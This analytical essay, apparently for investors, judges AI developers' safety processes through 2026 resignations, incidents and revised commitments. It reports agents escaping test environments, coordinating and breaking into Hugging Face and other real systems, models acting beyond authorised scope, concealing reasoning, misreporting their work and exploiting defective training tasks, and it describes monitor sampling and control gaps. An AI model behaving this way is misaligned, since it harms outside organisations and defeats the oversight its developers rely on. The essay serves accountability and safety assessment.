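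Safety headcount is only slightly better evidence of a mature safety process than a mission statement is. Like safety spending, it is useful mainly as a trend. It is worrying when safety staff shrinks relative to the number of people building models.

### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Staff are outsiders' best source on many of these signs, but their public statements are often about something else. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

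Coxon's accusation was narrower than it sounded. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not decide by themselves to build such powerful systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

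Coxon's only direct observation about Anthropic's compromises was therefore favourable to the company. It deserves some belief because it weakens his own case, but he had worked there for only four months and was not involved in release decisions. His main complaint is that no company should be racing to build superintelligence. Someone who believes that would resign from a careful developer as readily as from a careless one, so the likelihood ratio for the resignation itself is close to 1.

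Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also quotes his view that the risk from current models is low.

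Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is credible because he knows the subject and had good reason to say less while his employer, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares. But it describes a scientific problem that the whole industry shares. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI has also written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Hubinger's statement would count against Anthropic's process if the company's internal plans assumed a solution already existed.

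Anthropic responded that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM, but any of its rivals could say the same. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, which an investor can compare with release records.

| Statement | What it concerns | What an investor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: neither company is acting responsibly | Whether private companies should be in this race | Very little, because the dispute is mostly about values and forecasts |
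| Coxon: he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety | Process, as seen from pretraining | Release records, and staff who ran the tests |
| Hubinger: no plan to align superintelligence | An unsolved scientific problem | Whether internal plans depend on solving it by a certain date |
| Hubinger: risk from present models is low | The current models | Outside reviews of the company's risk reports |

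### Money, turnover and open letters

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that he was well informed, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* describes a November event at Stanford where the political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether owning them undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" but said he liked money. A few days later he promised to donate the full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

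Coxon's stake in OpenAI matters less than the exchange suggested. It gives him a reason to criticise Anthropic and protect OpenAI, yet he attacked both. The stake might cast a little doubt on what he said about Anthropic, but it makes his criticism of OpenAI more credible. Investors should consider whether a claim serves the speaker's interests before they discount it.

Assessors should also allow for ordinary turnover. If 10 percent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees leave each year and one in 50 of them publicly criticises the company's safety work, there will be about ten critics a year even if the safety process hasn't changed. A cluster of departures from one small team is more informative. In a safety team of 40 with the same turnover, about four people should leave in a year, and the chance that 12 or more leave is below one in 2,000 if they decide independently. But teammates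 don't always decide independently, and a rival may have hired several of them together.

Open letters are harder to use as evidence. In July 2026 employees of several developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The pension trustee Angelo Calvello, writing in Institutional Investor, reports over 1,300 signatures and quotes the statement's call for the United States to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories included Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI work. The statement said that society may need the option to buy time for safeguards and oversight, and that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone.

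An employee risks little by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed. The letter is credible evidence that people across the industry worry about how fast it is moving, which matters to a government deciding whether to regulate. It doesn't help an investor choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, because staff at both signed it and it doesn't describe any specific safety control at either company. Comparing how many safety staff signed at each company might help slightly, but differences could reflect only who organised the letter and where.

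### Who is free to speak?

Some testimony from people who left OpenAI in 2024 was more useful. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control systems much smarter than people, resigned that May and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so an investor with access to allocation records could have checked whether it kept the promise. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but that matters less because his complaint was specific.

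Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in the same week. Leike criticised the company's safety process, while Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. An investor who only counted resignations would have missed this difference. OpenAI then disbanded the team. The unfulfilled request for computing power and the end of the team are better evidence about OpenAI's safety process than either farewell message.

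Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, had left OpenAI a month earlier. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth as a result. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

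If such agreements mean that former staff would lose a large sum of money by speaking out, a weak developer will have as few public critics as a sound one. An investor who hears no complaints should therefore ask for the standard exit agreement, including the version in force when earlier staff left, before treating the silence as reassuring. The developer can also release former staff from their agreements so that they can talk to the investor.

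California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the bill. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates, and brief directors and officers each quarter.

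The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and it doesn't cover a post on X. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and someone who thinks the AI race is reckless may have no specific danger or violation to report, so investors can't expect the law to bring every concern into the open.

The internal channel could still produce useful evidence. A board should know how many reports came in last quarter, how many led to a change, and how long each took. If a company with thousands of employees has received none, staff may have had nothing to report, but they may equally distrust the channel or not know it exists. A few reports with recorded dates, followed by visible fixes, would be more reassuring than none.

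### The release OpenAI called off

A developer's sacrifices can also be evidence of a strong process. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that OpenAI did not name, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

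This signal is fairly believable. OpenAI tested the model before release, a named official gave specific reasons, and the company dropped a product a day before its annual developer conference. It also had commercial reasons to hurry. When it launched the previous model in early September, it was trying to win back business customers from Anthropic (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

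But OpenAI may have lost little by the cancellation. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to reuse the same base model for later versions, so it did not lose most of its investment. According to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, had already ruled out a stock market listing for 2026, so that was not at stake either. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation.

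Self-interest could also explain the decision to shelve the model. Businesses don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so even a company with no concern for public safety might hold it back. And OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. A sceptic would say that a developer with weak safety processes might have done the same in that position.

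The likelihood ratio shows how much this objection matters. Suppose there is initially a 30 percent chance that a developer's process is weak, and that a sound developer would have held this model back 50 percent of the time and a weak one 20 percent of the time. Learning that the developer held it back should then lower the chance of weak process to about 15 percent. If scrutiny and self-interest would have made a weak developer hold it back 40 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 26 percent, and the news is barely worth acting on.

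GPT-6.2 complicates the favourable reading of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting of its work was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been far worse than its successor, with the new problem small enough to accept, or OpenAI may have applied a lower bar the second time. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, but publication does not show which of these happened.

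OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with serious known weaknesses. Bensinger reports that OpenAI itself warned that the model was more likely to conceal its reasoning, which makes monitoring harder. Shelving one model is therefore poor evidence that the company will stop for every kind of safety problem. The release does not prove that OpenAI's standards are inconsistent, however, because a model can be harder to monitor and still better behaved.

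Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. If Altman declined, that would be weak evidence of insincerity, because a careful company might also object to the terms of a court order or to being the only developer bound by one.

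The decision also concerned only a public release. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, while the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. For an investor, the decision is therefore stronger evidence about OpenAI's control of releases than about its control of models inside the company. Anthropic's statement that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, by contrast, covers development but not what happens just before a launch.

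OpenAI could make its signal much stronger by showing an investor the pass mark for the two failed evaluations, the date staff wrote it down, and the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests. If the pass mark predates the results and GPT-6.2 meets it, the favourable reading is probably right.

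## What do safety incidents reveal about a developer's process?

Even careful developers have incidents, so how a developer handled one reveals more than the fact that it happened. A good account of the response consists largely of dates, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough of them for outsiders to compare the two companies.

### What to ask about an incident

An investor can first ask who found the incident and how long it had been going on. If the developer's own monitoring caught it within hours, at least one control worked. But if a victim found it after months, the developer might never have noticed it otherwise.

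It also matters whether anyone had seen warnings before the incident. If there were none, the company probably needs better monitoring, but if there were several and the company carried on, its monitoring worked and nobody was obliged to act on the warnings.

Companies often blame an incident on a single mistake. Investors should then ask what was supposed to catch the mistake. If nothing was, the company was missing a control, and somebody would probably have made a similar mistake eventually.

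Outside parties can also look at how soon the company told the people affected and whether the failure recurred after the fix. Prompt notice exposes a company to embarrassment and sometimes to a lawsuit, so a careless company will be tempted to delay it. A recurrence is especially damaging evidence because the company had already had a warning and a chance to act on it.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

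When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. The technical report OpenAI published in August gives a full chronology, much of it unflattering.

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared service, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, tightened access to it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

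Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach. Three days later, it disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible, after they had also attacked its internal systems and set off an alarm. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

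OpenAI's people and tools noticed something wrong three times before the breach, so its response was a greater weakness than its detection. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen nearly six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

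Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and the agents exploited software flaws that nobody had known about. The on-call staff in June may have seen only odd activity in a test designed to produce it. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that a service meant to help contain its agents had been under hostile control, and it gave itself about two days to understand why.

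### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment. The earliest case dated from April.

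Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, identified the three cases on the second, and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

Anthropic contrasts its "proactive review" with OpenAI's experience. It deserves some credit for doing the review, although it did so because of OpenAI. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Anthropic about the incidents, complains that the first went undetected for about three months and that nothing in the company's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught it.

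Anthropic's publications support him. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says it watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the company's latest risk report, puts the sampling rate for the relevant kind of traffic at 0.2 percent. If the monitor picks requests at random, it has only an 18 percent chance of checking at least one request in a test run of 100.

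The misunderstanding with Irregular was a slip, but it lasted because nobody checked the network connection before the tests began. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connection and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped.

It is less clear whether anyone had warnings. Casar asked if staff at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. By his account, Anthropic's reply of 24 August did not address the question. An investor should ask it again, because if staff had noticed unusual activity, Anthropic's case would look much more like OpenAI's.

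### Eleven months without a filter

The longest-running failure did not involve an attack. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations, to keep its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's August risk report on a gap in this protection. From May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and correct the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but in many cases not thoroughly enough to screen out even the less sophisticated people the classifiers were meant to stop.

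The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the records would have shown no sign of misuse whether or not there was any. Anthropic could have exposed the gap within days with a simple control, such as regularly sending a harmless test message that the classifier was supposed to block and checking that it did.

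Anthropic later had a model review what people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from people paid to probe the models for weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is reassuring about the contractors' conduct, but it doesn't show that the safeguard was working.

The gap also undermined a report that outsiders had relied on. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and rated the risk from its models in this area as "very low". It now says that the report failed to consider the contractor platforms at all, and that the rating should have been "low". Readers could not have discovered this from the report because Anthropic itself did not know which of its safeguards were running.

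### How soon should a developer tell the people affected?

Late notice can come from slow detection or from a decision to wait. An investor can tell which happened by asking for the date of the event, the date the company confirmed it, and the date it told those affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the intrusion began but on the same day it made the connection, so nearly all the delay was in detection. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest case and then three days to start telling people.

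OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, should face the same test. If OpenAI gave notice within days of confirming the access, its monitoring was at fault. If it had known for weeks, someone chose to wait, and an investor would want to know who decided and whether a rule allowed it. Although a company may need time to be sure of its facts, a government can protect its citizens' records sooner if it hears about a suspicion than if it hears only after the investigation is finished.

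The table compares three cases that the developers have described in detail.

| Question | Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Classifier gap (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it? | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Press accounts do not say |
| How long did it run? | About eight weeks from the first known internet access in late May to the shutdown, with a short break | About three months from the earliest case to its discovery | About eleven months |
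| Were there warnings? | Yes, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Anthropic had not answered this by 2 September, according to Casar | The same setting switched off the records that might have given one |
| Slip or missing control? | Unknown software flaws, and no clear rule for when to stop a test | A misunderstanding, and no check of the connection | A misapplied setting, and no effective check that the classifiers were on |
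| When did those affected hear? | The day OpenAI made the connection | From three days after Anthropic identified the cases | No known victims, and public disclosure about four months after the gap closed |
| Did it recur after a fix? | Yes, on 8 July, and partly on 20 September | There was no earlier fix, but a security drive begun in April had missed these tests | Anthropic thinks similar unknown gaps are more likely than it had assumed |

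OpenAI did worse than Anthropic at acting on what it knew, while Anthropic did worse at detecting problems, so they need different fixes. Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic a great deal in April, but it might have done little for OpenAI in June, when staff let the test continue after the alarm went off.

### Which responses changed the process?

Both companies responded to the summer's incidents by stopping work. Stopping limits the damage and is often the right first step, but the risk returns when the work restarts unless something else has changed.

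| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ended the test on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible by 25 July | Stopped an activity |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it validated safeguards | Stopped an activity, with a condition for restarting |
| OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Changed a process |
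| OpenAI is defining which model behaviours require escalation, and who may halt work | Will change a process once finished |
| Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks | Stopped an activity |
| Anthropic asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed | Changed a process, if testers comply |
| Anthropic runs a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | Changed a process |

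OpenAI's 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes because it reverses the default. The test on 27 June went on because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it, but under the new rule a test stops unless staff can show that the alarm is false. An investor could check whether staff follow the rule by asking how many times they have paused work for a false alarm. There should be several cases. If there are none, either the monitoring is remarkably precise or staff are still giving the models the benefit of the doubt.

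OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitoring. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's builders had never seen.

Anthropic's best-known reassignment of staff was part of a drive that began in early April, before the July disclosures. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. This was an expensive commitment, and Anthropic made it before any public embarrassment. But the company admits that the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside parties; its models were breaking into other people's systems during the months when it was working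 hardest on its defences.

Anthropic's explanation also changed over the summer. On 30 July it described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. On 31 August it added two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way to a convenient belief about where they were, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second account is less comfortable for the company because these problems are harder to fix than a network setting. Anthropic could have kept to its first explanation, so the revision is a modest sign that its investigation could change its conclusions.

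A halt also reduces risk only for the models it covers. Anthropic's pause on outside testing applied to models it had not yet released, so it did not cover Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic knew by 24 July had attacked real systems. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models, including Mythos 5, with reduced safeguards and internet access deliberately enabled. The cybersecurity blog reports that 10 of the 122 runs ended in unauthorised action against real targets, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. An investor would want to know whether Anthropic warned the institute before the test began.

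### What are the outside investigators looking at?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models behaved during the incident. It mostly reviewed its staff's response itself, although the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings and advised on procedures. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers, which can make it easier to keep findings confidential. The staff's behaviour matters at least as much as the models' for judging a process, but outsiders have less independent evidence about it. Anthropic said at the end of August that it was also planning a review by METR.

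Public officials can ask companies for information they would prefer not to share. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Casar questioned Anthropic by letter, without a subpoena. He says the company failed to answer most of his questions fully, including how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits. Politicians have their own reasons to sound dissatisfied, but the question about the models is a factual one that a company with good incident records should be able to answer.

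### A test of OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's plan of action, published on 26 August, described several independent layers of network restrictions, so that the failure of one would not let an agent out. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and within days paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to separate events over the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

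The September incident was another failure to contain an agent, and it counts against the new restrictions. But parts of the plan were still being built in August, so the agent may have got out through a gap OpenAI had not yet fixed. An investor should ask whether OpenAI had already listed that route as closed. If it had, the company's account of its own repairs becomes less reliable.

OpenAI handled this incident much better than it did in June. It stopped the run and also paused other work that had not gone wrong. But it was under far more scrutiny by then, so the improvement is only moderate evidence that the new rules are working.

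OpenAI said it would resume the paused work when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition outsiders cannot check. This matters because OpenAI was presumably also confident when it restarted on 7 July. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so at least some of the paused work had evidently restarted by then. An investor should ask what staff had to show before that restart, and when someone wrote that requirement down.

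### Causes the developers share

Some of the practices that contributed to these incidents were common. Both companies turned off the usual safeguards when testing their models' hacking ability, to see what the models could do without them. That is a legitimate aim, but without those safeguards the test environment was the main barrier, and at both companies it was weaker than staff believed. Axios notes that Meta has also admitted that its models hacked real systems during testing. If most developers ran tests this way, such an incident is weak evidence of how one developer compares with another.

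Flawed tasks are another shared cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the breach had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, apparently because agents that could not succeed honestly looked for another way. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden shortcuts.

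Anthropic had a similar problem. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as defective. To find out how much such defects matter, it later trained a model on 80 tasks it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before that training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The company ran the experiment itself and another AI model simulated the surroundings, so the result may not carry over fully to real systems. It still suggests that quality control of training tasks is part of a developer's safety process.

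Staff at both companies also dismissed warnings. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue despite a warning, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about defective training tasks as false positives. An investor could ask any developer how many automated warnings its staff dismissed last quarter and how many of those dismissals someone else checked.

Test contractors connect the developers more directly. Irregular has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the AI Security Institute's July test. One contractor's mistake can therefore cause incidents at several developers, and an investor who counts these as independent signs of weak process will overstate the evidence. But a shared contractor that finds a faulty setting while working for one client can check for it at the others, provided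 its contracts let it warn them.

The developer is still accountable because it chooses the contractor, supplies the model and decides which safeguards to remove. It therefore has good reason to check the environment itself. Anthropic seems to accept this and says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

### Do careful developers simply report more?

A company that never searches its records will have few incidents to disclose. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006. Suppose a rival had the same six but reviewed only a random 1 percent of its runs. It would have a 94 percent chance of finding none of them, and could then truthfully say that it knew of no such incidents. Ranking the two companies by disclosed incidents would then favor the rival, even though it had reviewed far less of its records.

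This is a good reason not to count incidents, but an incident is still evidence about a developer's process. An investor can credit Anthropic for a thorough search and still fault it for the three months when nobody searched. thezvi is similarly mixed, considering the August risk report a moderately positive sign because it discloses so much that the company could have left out. Yet he doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious failure, since it searched only after a rival's disclosure prompted it to.

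Credit for a disclosure should also depend on whether the company could have kept quiet. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to law enforcement and found traces that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI had little choice about admitting its role, though it could have said much less about the warnings in May and June. The organisations Anthropic contacted did not know anything had happened, and no outsider seems to have known about the classifier gap. Those disclosures were more voluntary, although Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public and would have faced liability for hiding a serious failure.

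Even a candid company can report only the incidents it detects. The cybersecurity blog describes another case from the August risk report, in which one of Anthropic's agents deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive system. The company was monitoring neither the employee's use of AI nor the agent's actions, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had only read something it shouldn't have, the case would probably not be in the report. The Next Web adds that Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version, although, according to a review of the draft it had requested from a Claude model, it could have published an abstracted account.

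An investor comparing developers should therefore ask each one how many test runs it has searched, over what period, and what share of its internal AI use its monitors cover. A developer that discloses nothing and can't answer has given no evidence that its tests are safer than Anthropic's.

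## What do broken or rewritten commitments reveal?

An incident becomes evidence only if someone detects and discloses it. A published commitment is easier to use because it is dated and public, and outsiders can often check whether the company kept it. Some commitments are quite specific. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected its security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks. That would be 265 to 530 of the 5,300 employees it had in September 2026, and an investor could ask for the actual number.

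Keeping a promise is good evidence of sound process only if the company had to give something up to do so. Many safety commitments apply only once a model reaches a certain capability, and until then the company has neither kept nor broken them.

Counting broken promises can also mislead. A developer that breaks two of its 40 specific commitments has kept 95 percent of them. By that count, it still looks worse than a rival with five commitments too vague to really break, even though outsiders know much less about the rival.

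### Breach, delay, weakening and revision

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Hexham AI, promises to publish its safety test results on the day it launches each model. If it never publishes the results for a model it has launched, it has breached the commitment. If it publishes them three weeks after launch, it has fulfilled the commitment late, and customers have used the model for three weeks without the results.

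Hexham could instead change the promise to "within 90 days" a week before the launch. It would then break no promise, but its customers would be no better off than if it had published late. Anyone who compares Hexham's conduct only with its current policy will miss the change, so outsiders need to keep the old versions. The change would show that the launch date mattered more to Hexham than the policy, though it would be mildly encouraging that somebody there had read the policy before the launch.

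A revision that comes with reasons, by contrast, could be an improvement. In January, Hexham might announce that from July it will publish only a summary of its results, because people had used earlier results to get around its safeguards. It might also announce that three outside evaluators will receive the full results.

Anthropic weakened some commitments shortly before they would have applied. Its policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are stricter for more capable models. On 31 March 2025, the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level before it built models at the current one. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

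Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats them than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it six months earlier.

### The pause Anthropic promised

The best-known change concerns Anthropic's commitment to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic was more explicit in version 2.2, writing that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

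That pledge was weaker than it sounded. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, and Anthropic expected to need stronger restrictions only rarely. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency" and that Anthropic widened it in the second version.

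Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research.

| Situation when safeguards are not ready | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
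|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals | Restrict release and further training | Delay, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with a comparable model has a strong safety case | Restrict release and further training | Delay until it matches those rivals |
| Rivals are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | Restrict release and further training, unless it uses the exception | No commitment to delay |

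The last row probably describes the most likely situation, since several developers have models of similar strength. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), the company promises that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applies, but outsiders could hardly ever show that it had failed to consider a pause.

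### Why did Anthropic drop the pledge?

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were harder to apply than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also says that US politics has shifted towards competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards it once had in mind may be impossible for one company to implement. It cites a RAND report that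 calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A rule that discourages honest measurement can make the measurements everyone relies on less accurate.

The critics have good points too. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because the pledge had made doing so embarrassing. An actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk and then justifies the release will get less attention. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

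The collective problem already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The company had hoped governments would step in before its models reached the higher levels, but by 2026 they had not. The pledge was therefore partly a bet on regulation, though Anthropic did not present it that way to most readers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression.

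For an investor, the most useful lesson of the episode is that Anthropic gained a reputation from a stronger promise than the one it had written, though anyone could have read the footnote. thezvi, who thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, still prefers an open admission to a silent change just before a release. That preference is reasonable, and the admission does support Anthropic's honesty in February 2026, but it also means that outsiders should give less weight to whatever the company promises to do in a future emergency.

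### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 introduced the risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals on which the company will grade itself. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost.

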